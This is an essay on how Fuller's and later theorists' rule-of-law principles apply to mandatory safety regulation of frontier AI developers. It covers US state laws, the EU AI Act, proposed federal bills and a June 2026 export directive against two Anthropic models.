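# Rule-of-law constraints on mandatory safety regulation of AI developers

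## What the rule of law requires, and which safety rules bind AI developers

The rule of law is the ideal that a government acts through known, general and stable rules, applies them as written and lets people challenge its decisions, instead of acting at an official's will. The ideal goes back to ancient Greece, and for most of its history it concerned kings, police and tax collectors. It now also applies to how governments regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2024 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on how these companies must handle severe risks from their models, and members of the US Congress have proposed stricter ones.

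People who disagree about how strict safety laws for AI developers should be often agree about how those laws should be made and applied. They think a binding rule should come with notice, be clear and stable, apply to every company alike, and be open to challenge in court. It is harder to say whether a government can commit to all of these requirements without also deciding how much safety to demand, from whom, and at what cost. The answer depends on exactly what the requirements are and what kind of regulation they govern.

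### Fuller's eight principles

Most modern lists of what the rule of law requires descend from one by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he drew it from a story about Rex, a king who keeps failing to reform his country's law. Rex first settles disputes one at a time, but his subjects cannot work out what principles guide him. The London Review of Books' *Thoughtfulness and the Rule of Law* recounts how he then writes general rules but keeps them secret. *Declaring Law* (Harmon, 2025) describes his later attempts as at times retroactive, self-contradictory or impossible to obey. Fuller took one principle from each kind of failure. The AI examples below are invented.

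1. Generality: laws take the form of general rules. A statute forbidding one named company to train a new model would fail this test.
2. Publicity: the government publishes its laws. A regulator could not reject a model for having a capability on a secret list.
3. Prospectivity: laws apply to the future. A law passed in 2027 could not punish a release in 2026 that no rule then forbade.
4. Clarity: people can understand what the law demands. "Models must be safe enough", with no further guidance, tells a developer very little.
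5. Consistency: laws do not contradict one another. A developer cannot obey both a state law that makes it publish its bioweapons tests and a federal rule that makes it keep them secret.
6. Feasibility: people are able to comply. Nobody could prove before release that a model will never give a harmful answer.
7. Stability: the law does not change too fast. A threshold that moved every month would move several times during one long training run.
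8. Congruence: officials apply the law as it stands. If the law allows fifteen days to report an incident, a regulator may not fine a company it dislikes on the tenth.

No legal system satisfies all eight principles perfectly, and the principles can conflict. An agency that rewrites a vague rule to make it clearer also makes the law less stable. Fuller wrote of an "aspiration toward perfection in legality", and later theorists likewise treat compliance as a matter of degree. Fuller thought the word "law" stops applying only in extreme cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), he was ready to say that a dictatorship had no law if its judges ignored the statutes they claimed to enforce and it used retroactive decrees to legalize its own illegal acts.

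The form of a rule matters for two main reasons, predictability and dignity. People who know in advance how officials will use their power can plan around it, which the economist Friedrich Hayek thought indispensable to liberty. On dignity, Fuller argued that judging someone by a secret or retroactive law shows indifference to that person's ability to understand and follow rules. (His opponent H. L. A. Hart thought the eight principles were only rules of efficiency.) The argument from predictability seems to apply straightforwardly to AI developers, because a training run is a large investment made months before the release that a regulator might forbid. The argument from dignity applies less easily, since Fuller was writing about human beings and a frontier developer is a corporation.

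### Courts, discretion and hearings

Fuller's list includes almost nothing about courts. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who defended a deliberately narrow account of the rule of law, filled much of that gap in "The Rule of Law and Its Virtue" (1977). He kept the demands for prospective, open, clear and stable laws. Like Hart, he also required natural justice, meaning an open and fair hearing without bias. Lucy's *The Rule of Law and Private Law* identifies four requirements that Raz added to those of Fuller and Hart: independent judges, easily accessible courts, judicial power to review compliance with the other principles, and limits on the discretion of police and prosecutors, so that they cannot pervert the law by choosing when to enforce it.

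Raz's most useful point for AI regulation concerns orders addressed to a particular person. Governments cannot do without such orders. His examples are a constable directing traffic and an authority granting a licence, which *Administrative Law's Virtues and Vices* (2018), an essay on the Canadian law blog Double Aspect, quotes at length. Because these orders are short-lived and hard to foresee, they run against the basic idea of the rule of law. Raz's remedy was to make them under durable general rules, some giving officials the power to issue the orders and others instructing them how to use that power. An order to hold back one AI model is an order of this kind. On Raz's account, it can be fully lawful if a general statute already states who may issue it, on what findings and by what procedure.

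Raz described the courts' task here as "very limited", since they check whether officials kept to the rule of law, not whether the policy was wise. He did not say how closely they should check. Double Aspect infers that judges must decide the legal questions without deferring to the agency, because an agency that interprets its own powers can change them whenever its policy changes. This inference is reasonable, but it goes further than Raz did.

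Jeremy Waldron, in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, thinks that philosophers have had the emphasis wrong. When people in Pakistan called for the rule of law, he observes, they were objecting to the dismissal of judges, and lawyers for the detainees at Guantanamo Bay wanted hearings. He therefore sets beside Fuller's eight principles a list of ten procedural ones. They apply whenever a government imposes a "penalty, stigma, or serious loss" on someone:

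- an impartial tribunal that must decide on evidence and legal argument, with a legally trained judge independent of the rest of government;
- a lawyer and time to prepare, and the right to be present at every critical stage;
- the right to confront witnesses, to present evidence, and to have an assurance that the government gathered its own evidence properly;
- the right to argue about what the law means, to hear reasons that respond to the argument, and to appeal.

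A safety regulator could do all three things that trigger the list. A fine is a penalty, a public finding that a model is dangerous is a stigma, and an order blocking a release may be a very serious loss. A courtroom is less obviously the right place to prevent them. Fuller himself, in a passage Waldron quotes, warned lawyers against their inclination to "judicialize" every function of government, and thought adjudication a poor instrument for managing an economy. Deciding whether an untested model is safe to release is partly a technical forecast, which cross-examination may not improve much. Waldron would reply that the company still has a point of view on how the rule applies to it, and that a system that gives it no chance to present that view is not governing by law.

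Waldron's list is also in tension with Fuller's. If a developer may argue that its model falls outside a rule on the best reading of the whole statute, nobody can be certain what the rule covers until a tribunal decides. Waldron accepts that argument lowers certainty and calls the tension "largely unavoidable". A company's requests for bright-line rules and for generous rights of appeal therefore partly conflict.

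### Form and content, rules and standards

All of these requirements concern the form of laws and how officials apply them. An account of the rule of law that includes only such requirements is a formal, or thin, conception. Waldron would distinguish "formal" from "procedural" requirements, but neither kind dictates a policy's aim, so "formal" covers both here.

A substantive, or thick, conception adds requirements about the content of laws. The British judge Tom Bingham held that a state which savagely persecutes part of its people does not observe the rule of law, even if it scrupulously follows the detailed statutes that authorise the persecution. Others would add private property, a presumption of liberty or the right to vote. Raz objected that this turns one virtue of a legal system into "a complete social philosophy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the worry that once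 the rule of law includes one political ideal, the supporters of every other ideal will want theirs included too.

People who define the rule of law to include property rights and a presumption of liberty can call a licence for training AI models a breach of it, while people who include human rights can say the same of a state that leaves dangerous models unregulated. Their disagreement about how strict regulation should be then becomes a disagreement about the definition. Bingham may still be right about what the ideal means, but only a thin conception could be common ground between people who want strict regulation and people who want little.

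Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards, using "rule" in a narrower sense than usual. A rule fixes its content in advance, like a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, while a standard leaves the content to judgment in each case, like a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Many provisions mix the two. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI statute, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities or models will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The numerical thresholds work as a rule, but "foreseeable and material" is a standard that two competent engineers could apply differently.

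Theorists who prize predictability in the rule of law favour precise rules. Waldron points out that law has always contained standards too, and that lawmakers who use them show some faith in people's ability to judge what is reasonable. So a vague word in a statute does not automatically violate the rule of law. How much vagueness is tolerable depends on what else the developer can consult, such as regulations, guidance or earlier decisions.

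In the United States, much of that detail comes from agencies. Federal agencies usually make rules through notice and comment, under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a draft rule, accepts comments from anyone, and answers the significant ones before the rule becomes binding. The Act makes exceptions, including when an agency has good cause to skip the procedure. Notice and comment directly serves publicity and prospectivity. It also gives companies a chance to argue, similar to the one Waldron wants, but while officials are writing a rule, before they apply it to anyone.

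### The laws on the books

California was the first American state to pass a frontier AI safety law. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, followed in December 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it but objected that the draft imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", which is a concern about clarity, one of Fuller's requirements for law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes amendments, signed on March 27, 2026, that bring the act close to California's. Developers do not have to comply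 until January 1, 2027, so the amendments did little to make the law less stable for them.

Illinois has since enacted SB 315. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk".

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report before releasing a new model; send the state assessments of catastrophic risk; report critical safety incidents |
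| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties again above $500 million in revenue | The same framework and reports as in California; file disclosures with the state; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Duties like those in California and New York, plus an evaluation by an outside party |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, by presumption, and of smaller models that the European Commission designates | Test the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft and attack |

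This section relies on the summary of California's duties for AI developers in Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York's required frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's, as is its definition of catastrophic risk.

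The penalties differ far more than the duties do. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the New York law and can write further rules. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $600 million.

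Europe's law is also the widest in scope. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, international and industry frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and types of harm than any American state law. The American laws concentrate on mass casualties and very large economic losses, while the EU regime also covers large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental harm. At their core, all nine frameworks nevertheless call for developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and take steps to reduce them.

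### Disclosure, safety standards and the power to block

Laws that use similar wording can demand very different things from a developer. The weakest demand is disclosure, which requires the developer to tell the public or the government what it does about risk. A stronger one is a duty to meet a safety standard, which the developer breaches if its precautions are not good enough. The strongest is a power to block, which lets an official stop a model from being trained, released or kept on the market. The rule-of-law requirements matter more as the demand grows, because a company could lose most of a year's work if it is wrongly ordered to withdraw a model, whereas answering a mistaken request for a report takes some staff time.

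The American state laws rest mainly on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting leaves society exposed. The state therefore lets the companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and gives public bodies the means to check it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a generally pro-market think tank, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point.

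These laws contain a partial exception. A large developer in California commits a violation if it fails to follow its own published framework, and New York requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" theirs, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The state thus enforces a safety standard that the company wrote and can rewrite. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is almost ideal legality for developers, since a rule they wrote themselves could not surprise them, but it is less reassuring for everyone else. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, alleges that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around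 them in the past two years.

Illinois goes further by requiring an outside evaluation. According to CSIS, California's legislature added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and New York dropped a similar one after fierce opposition. Both states now ask developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. An outside check makes a company's statements more believable, but does not by itself establish how safe a model must be.

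ARI wrote in August 2026 that no existing law requires a developer's precautions to be adequate to the risk. That seems right about American laws but too broad for Europe's. The AI Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, which is a duty to meet a safety standard, though a loosely worded one. It also lets the Commission restrict a model or order its withdrawal or recall. No American state has adopted similar rules. SB 1047 contained duties on shutting models down, but CSIS found none in the newer bills of California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

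Disclosure and blocking are closer than this ordering suggests. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, revives a 2023 proposal for a national registry of frontier models. A developer would tell the government, in confidence, how large its model is, what data it used, what tests it ran and what it knows about the model's dangers. Registration would not require passing any test. But commercial customers could lawfully use only registered models and would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration. Hadfield presents this power as an advantage. It also means that a statute that appears to require only disclosure can contain most of what a ban needs, and whether it works as a ban depends on the rules for suspension.

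The federal government has meanwhile restricted access to AI models without any statute designed for frontier AI. In June 2026 it issued an export control directive cutting off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. An executive order the same month set up only voluntary testing before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs such tests under agreements with five developers.

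Congress has passed no safety rules for AI developers. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in early December 2026, describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add a power to block models but set no binding federal safety standards, so a great deal depends on the grounds the bill gives for using that power.

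## The claim that procedure can be neutral between policies

The hope that both sides could settle procedure first, and argue about strictness later, rests on a short argument.

1. Procedural requirements concern how officials make and apply rules, not how much the rules demand.
2. A legislature can write a safety policy of any strictness in a form that meets the requirements.
3. People who disagree about strictness share the reasons for wanting officials to meet them.
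4. So people can fix the requirements first and leave the choice of policy to ordinary politics.

The requirements here are those of the thin conception, from publicity to a right of appeal, which makes premise 1 true more or less by definition. The rest depends on what "neutral" means. It can mean three things:

- **Neutrality of justification:** people with opposed policy aims can all accept the reasons for a requirement.
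- **Neutrality of content:** legislators can write any policy, strict or lax, in a form that meets it.
- **Neutrality of effect:** it does not make some policies costlier, slower or less likely than others.

A procedure can be neutral in some senses but not in others. Suppose a parliament requires a two-thirds majority for every new law. Members can still pass a law with any content, and they may all accept the reason for the rule, that laws should not be reversed after each election. But the rule helps whoever likes the laws already in force, so it lacks neutrality of effect.

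Premises 2 and 3 concern neutrality of content and neutrality of justification, but no premise concerns neutrality of effect. If "leave the choice to politics" means only that the requirements do not dictate an answer, premises 2 and 3 are enough. If it means that nobody is put at a disadvantage by agreeing to the requirements, the argument also needs neutrality of effect. On the first, weaker reading, the argument probably won't persuade many people, because a campaigner who expects the requirements to delay a licensing law by three years and a disclosure law by three months has good reason to bargain over them.

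### Three legislatures

Imagine three countries whose legislatures all accept Fuller's eight principles and disagree about everything else to do with AI.

The first passes a law requiring any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish the results of certain safety tests thirty days before release.

The second passes a law that bars anyone from releasing such a model without a licence. The statute specifies the tests and the pass marks, gives an agency ninety days to decide, and lets a developer appeal a refusal in court.

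The third wants to ban superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Its first draft prohibits anyone from building such AI. That draft does badly on clarity, because engineers disagree about what would count, and arguably on feasibility, because a developer may not know what a model can do until training is over. The drafters replace it with a ban on any training run above 10^28 operations. A company can calculate how many operations a run will use before starting it.

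All three legislatures publish their laws, give a year's notice, bind every company and repeal anything that conflicts. Congruence depends on the officials who later enforce the law, so drafting cannot guarantee it, but the example assumes that these officials are honest.

All three laws comply with the rule of law, although one requires a document and another forbids the industry's most ambitious projects. This is good evidence that the rule of law is neutral between levels of strictness. A ban does not violate it just by being a ban, and it permits measures stronger than disclosure. The ban does better than the licence in one respect, because its enforcers only have to check a number, while the licensing agency has to judge each model, which leaves more room for error and favouritism.

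The thought experiment shows that a legislature can be as strict as it likes and still meet rule-of-law constraints, but not that it can always regulate exactly what it wants to. The third legislature set out to ban superintelligence and ended up banning large training runs, so its law will stop some harmless models and miss a dangerous one trained more efficiently. The disclosure law stayed very close to its original aim. A law departs furthest from its aim when the target is hard to measure.

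Some methods of regulating cannot be made to comply with the rule of law. A fourth legislature might let a minister stop any model for any reason, because its members think that nobody can list the dangers of AI in advance. They could be right about the dangers, but no drafting will make that power clear or predictable. The nearest compliant version is the kind of durable statute that Raz recommended for individual orders, and that is a different policy. Supporters of the rule of law can fairly reply that it is meant to exclude unlimited discretion. In that case, the rule of law is neutral about how much safety a government demands, but not about every way of pursuing it.

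The experiment does not test whether procedure is neutral in its effects, because it gives every legislature all the time and expertise it needs. Real drafters of a licensing law would have to choose tests and pass marks that scientists still dispute, while drafters of a disclosure law could ask for whatever tests the company ran. A legislature that passes nothing meets the requirements automatically, since they constrain only a government that acts.

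The experiment also tells us nothing about justification. Three legislatures can follow the same principles for incompatible reasons.

### Fuller, Hart and the poisoner

Philosophers have disagreed about why to follow Fuller's eight principles since he first proposed them. Fuller called them the "internal morality of law", a label H. L. A. Hart rejected in a review of Fuller's book. *Fuller's Faith* (Cliteur 1999) recounts that Hart would accept "principles of good craftsmanship" but not a morality. Hart pointed out that poisoning also has a purpose and that a thoughtful poisoner could work out principles for doing it well, but nobody would call those principles the morality of poisoning. Hart thought Fuller had confused acting efficiently with acting morally. Other critics offered variants, including the internal morality of golf and of safecracking.

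Raz made a similar point by comparing a legal system to a knife. As Double Aspect explains the comparison, a knife has to be sharp to be useful, and a legal system has to comply with the rule of law to be effective, but neither fact makes the user's purpose good. Raz also called the rule of law "essentially a negative value", a phrase that Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, quotes from his early account. The rule of law protects people from dangers that law itself creates, such as retroactive statutes.

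Hart's and Raz's views seem to strongly support the neutrality argument. If rule-of-law principles just make law work better, then anyone who wants a law to work has a reason to follow them, whatever the law is for.

The legal philosopher Nigel Simmonds objected, and Cliteur agrees, that this account doesn't specify what the principles are efficient for. If a government only wants to suppress opposition, unpredictable officials and secret directives will probably serve it better than published rules. The principles are efficient for governing people through rules, so their efficiency is a reason to follow them only for someone who already values that kind of government. A person whose only goal is to prevent an AI catastrophe might also prefer secrecy, though from far better motives, because developers who don't know which capabilities will lead a regulator to block a model can't train one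 to stay just under the threshold. On a pure efficiency account, publicity would lose its point wherever secrecy prevented more disasters.

Hart may not have held such a pure view. Waldron (2008) argues in *Positivism and Legality* that Hart never gave Fuller a clear response, suggesting in some writings that Fuller's principles have moral significance and scorning the idea in others.

Fuller (1965), in *A Reply to Professors Cohen and Dworkin*, granted that the principles could be means to an end, but the end was a particular kind of order, in which people guide their own conduct by general rules. Citizens in such an order feel some duty to obey the law, and officials can exploit that feeling. In an example Fuller took from a sociologist's study of a federal agency, a washroom notice forbade using more than one paper towel. Everyone ignored it, including senior officials, but an agent who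 had clashed with superiors was reprimanded for taking an extra towel in front of an official. Supervisors could use the unenforced rule to punish anyone they chose while appearing to act lawfully.

Ronald Dworkin, then one of Fuller's critics, saw no special morality in any of this. He argued that if a government hounds a man to death with a retroactive statute, it does wrong because it kills him, and using a statute makes the act no worse than using an axe would. Fuller thought this missed a second wrong, because lawmakers have a duty, as part of their office, not to undermine the law they ask others to obey.

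Fuller also made a bolder claim, that lawful form makes bad aims less likely. He conceded that an evil ruler could still respect all eight principles. But he thought that people do most injustice "not with the fists, but with the elbows", without ever spelling out what they are doing, and that a ruler who has to state an unjust rule must face its injustice. He claimed only that "order, coherence, and clarity have an affinity with goodness and moral behavior".

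Even if Fuller was right, the affinity favours neither strict nor lax AI policy. It would count against officials who wanted to punish a company for its politics and call it safety, because they would struggle to write that aim into a public statute. But supporters and opponents of licensing already state their aims openly. Fuller himself titled a section of *The Morality of Law* "The Neutrality of the Law's Internal Morality toward Substantive Aims". One can therefore side with him against Hart and still accept premise 2.

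The dispute matters more for how firmly people will hold to the requirements under pressure than for which requirements they accept. People who agree on the same list today could disagree about how to apply it in the first emergency. Someone who values publicity only as a tool will drop it when it stops helping, while someone who agrees with Fuller will think that secrecy wrongs the company even when it is justified.

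Raz also thought that governments may sometimes give up part of the rule of law, because it is only one virtue of a legal system. Craig explains in *Formal and Substantive Conceptions of the Rule of Law* that a government may therefore reasonably accept looser, more discretionary provisions if they are the best or only way to reach a goal. His example is a law whose drafters cannot foresee every eventuality in enough detail, a situation much like regulating frontier AI. But people who fear catastrophe will trade away more clarity for safety than people who fear overregulation will. The requirements may be neutral in content, but the weight each person gives them still depends on the policy disagreement they were supposed to be neutral about.

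Late in life, Raz revised his account in *The Law's Own Virtue* (2018), which held that the rule of law requires government action to show an intention to serve the interests of the governed. Double Aspect's *Lost Virtue* (2018) quotes his proviso that honest mistakes about those interests belong to ordinary politics and do not violate the rule of law. A legislature that sincerely banned too much or too little AI would therefore comply, but a minister who blocked a model to help a friend's company would violate the rule of law even under a good statute. Raz's later view thus excludes corrupt government but is neutral between strict and lax policy. For the AI debate, this is probably an improvement on his earlier knife analogy, since neither side openly defends corrupt regulation.

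Some evidence suggests that legal form affects people's attitudes whatever the content of the law. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which respondents in China saw policies as more legitimate when they had a legal basis, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. This held even for online censorship, a controversial policy. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to speak, had a larger effect. The respondents live under an authoritarian government, and Abiri expects legitimacy that rests on form alone to be fragile in democracies. Still, the finding fits uncomfortably well with Raz's comparison of the rule of law to a knife. Abiri also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations publish rules and set up review boards that constrain nothing.

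### Hayek, Dworkin and other dissenters

Friedrich Hayek did not consider the rule of law neutral about economic policy. Near the end of the Second World War, he argued that the administrative methods needed for total mobilisation must not continue in peacetime. He wanted government to be "bound by rules fixed and announced before-hand", a requirement similar to Fuller's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also required that the rules not be aimed at particular people and that the government have no expectation about their specific effects. An authority that decides how much steel each factory receives cannot meet those conditions. Hayek thus derived limits on economic planning from the form of law, and later opponents of the welfare state built on his work.

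Hayek's conditions give a strange result for the three legislatures. The disclosure law and the ban both apply to everyone through a numerical threshold. The licensing law, which most people would place between them in severity, meets the conditions least well because an agency decides each case. Hayek would surely have objected to a ban on other grounds, but he could not have objected on this one. He also wrote that following a rule is hardly subjection to another person's will if that person "does not know of my existence". Legislators who write a law for frontier developers can name nearly all of them, so a strict reading of Hayek counts against any such law, even a mild one.

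A formal principle can favour a policy depending on how it is interpreted. The Victorian constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey held that the state may not make anyone "suffer in body or goods" except for a breach of law established in the ordinary courts. Craig reads this as a purely formal demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that one could also read "goods" to cover the refusal of a licence, in which case the principle would forbid all discretionary regulation of commerce. Only this broader reading would strike down the second legislature's law.

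The legal scholar Richard Epstein accepts that the rule of law and private property are separate ideas, but thinks they are connected in practice because even an austere rule of law tends to prohibit the regulations that worry property owners. If he is right, procedure is not neutral in its effects, and people who want little regulation have a motive for procedural rigour that their opponents lack. The imaginary ban is a counterexample, because it restricts property severely yet complies with the rule of law. Epstein's point is stronger against regulation that relies on official discretion, as much safety regulation does.

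Dworkin, who had criticized Fuller in 1965, later rejected neutrality for a different reason. He distinguished two conceptions of the rule of law and preferred the second. Under the "rule book" conception, a government may use its power against individuals only under rules it has set out in advance and made available to all. Under the "rights" conception, the rule of law is rule by "an accurate public conception of individual rights", and the rules in the book must capture the moral rights people really have. Dworkin still gave weight to the rule book, because he thought people in a democracy have at least a strong claim to see courts enforce the rights their legislature enacted.

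On the rights conception, judging whether an AI safety law satisfies the rule of law requires first answering some hard moral questions, such as whether a company has a right to release a model, as speech or as property, and whether the public has a right not to face even a small chance of catastrophe without its consent. Someone who wants to fix the rule-of-law requirements first is trying to postpone these questions. Dworkin's view does not refute the neutrality argument, since one can reject his definition and keep the thin one. Craig warns that claiming the rule of law demands a certain freedom will meet less opposition than openly appealing to a particular theory of justice, even when the two claims have the same content.

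The legal theorist Trevor Allan raises a subtler objection. He argues that formal requirements rest on moral ideals such as autonomy, so form cannot be cleanly separated from substance. Craig agrees that they rest on such ideals but denies that much follows, because a general belief in autonomy does not determine which specific freedoms the law must protect. This seems right for AI as well. A neutral justification can appeal to values, as long as the opponents share them. For example, someone can think that companies deserve a chance to plan and that the largest training runs should be illegal.

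Roberto Unger, a critic from the left, argued that formal legality made power look impersonal while the content of the law reflected the interests of the dominant class. Craig finds this partly circular, because the formal rule of law was never meant to cure inequality. Unger also argued that when governments take on complex aims, such as health and safety, clear general rules stop working, and legislators turn to vague ones that leave agencies and courts to weigh those aims. Craig doubts that this is as common as Unger supposed, and suggests that a society may knowingly give up some legality for other ends. Unger's second argument is the more troubling one for frontier AI because, if it holds, a demand for clear rules will be a much greater obstacle to requiring developers to make models safe than to requiring them to publish a report.

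### The same words in the AI debate

People with quite different ideas about AI policy now appeal to the same principles. After the federal government's export directive of June 2026 against two Anthropic models, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier wrote a critique for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He offered three tenets he thought most people would accept. Publicity means affected parties know the rules that govern them. Prospectivity means they can adjust their conduct to those rules and are not held responsible for earlier conduct. Legality means everyone acts only where they have clear authority. Fuller used the term more broadly, calling all eight of his principles "principles of legality."

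Frazier also appealed to generality, writing that if the restrictions were lawful and necessary, the government should be sending similar letters to other developers whose models have comparable abilities. Taken literally, this requires consistency, not leniency, since a government could comply by restricting all such developers.

Anthropic objected to the directive too, but not to the government having the power to block models. It asked that officials use the power through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the company's chief executive, proposes requiring outside experts to test each model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, much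 as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Amodei thinks that stricter measures may become necessary.

Frazier also wants Congress to act, but his reasons favor a lighter regime. He argues that erratic enforcement discourages innovation, and cites a report that ranks the rule of law as the most influential factor in long-term growth. In another Cato article, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) warns that an unchecked power to sanction AI companies endangers constitutionally protected expression. Neither argument would persuade someone who wants frontier development to slow down or stop. That person is trying to prevent faster innovation, and a right to free expression belongs to the substantive conception of the rule of law.

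These particular justifications are therefore not neutral, although others may be. Supporters of strict regulation have their own reason to oppose arbitrary decisions by officials. An official who can block a model without a rule can also approve one the same way, perhaps because the company has friends in government. Amodei's demand for protection against favouritism fits this reason, and a libertarian can accept it too.

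Frazier and Anthropic agree less as their terms are defined more precisely. They agree most on legality, where both want officials to have clear authority before they act. Congress could grant broad or narrow authority, and the requirement is neutral between the two, though it favours the status quo until Congress legislates.

Transparency is harder to keep neutral. Both sides would have the government publish its rules. Frazier also complained that Anthropic, not the government, announced the decision, while accepting that governments often have reason to delay news of enforcement. But if officials block a model because someone has found a way around its safeguards, publishing the evidence could help attackers. Those who worry most about misuse will want to keep more of it secret, so people who disagree about how strict regulation should be will also disagree about what "transparent" means.

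Prospectivity raises much the same problem. If it requires a published rule about each specific danger, the government cannot respond to a danger it discovers after a model's release. If a general statute is enough, the requirement rules out little, and officials may still apply the statute in ways that surprise a company. Fairness requires a test of which models are alike, and a test based on size will group them differently from one based on capabilities.

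The phrase "grounded in technical facts" appears in neither Fuller's list nor Frazier's, and it may be the easiest to agree to and the least settled. In June, the government had a technical fact, a reported weakness in one model's safeguards. Frazier quotes a security executive who thought the information the model gave was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. The two sides disagreed about how much the weakness mattered, which can't be determined from test results alone. If experts cannot tell whether a new model is dangerous, a regulator that must prove danger will let the company release it and one that waits for proof of safety will not, yet both can truthfully say that they followed the technical facts.

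Frazier and Anthropic could probably agree easily on a joint statement against secret rules and unauthorised orders. It would be useful because it would condemn real abuses under either a strict regime or a lax one. But Anthropic also wants a power to block "unsafe" deployments. To define "unsafe" together, they would have to decide how much risk the public should bear, which is not a procedural question.

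## Advance notice

Frazier and Anthropic both complained that the June directive came without proper warning. A warning can mean at least three things, and a government can give one without the others:

- **Notice of the rule** comes before a company acts. A developer deciding whether to train or release a model can find out what the law forbids.
- **Lead time** runs from the announcement of a new rule to the day it binds. A developer can use it to finish or change projects that it began under the old rule.
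- **Notice of the action** comes before an official applies a rule to one company. The company learns what the official intends and why, and can answer or fix the problem first.

Advance notice can mean notice of a rule, lead time before the rule takes effect, or notice of an action against a particular person. A speed limit sign gives drivers notice of the rule. If the town lowers the limit, posting the new signs a month early gives them lead time. A letter sent before officials suspend a driver's licence gives notice of the action. Fuller's principles of publicity and prospectivity require notice of the rule. Waldron's procedural list covers notice of the action, since nobody can prepare a case against an unannounced decision. Lead time matters most to companies with long projects, and neither list includes a standard for how much is enough.

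### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release of Fable and that the government did not object.

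On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to Anthropic's side, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

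The letter came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's main sentence, which requires Anthropic "until further notice" to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited export control laws, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says officials had given the company only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak.

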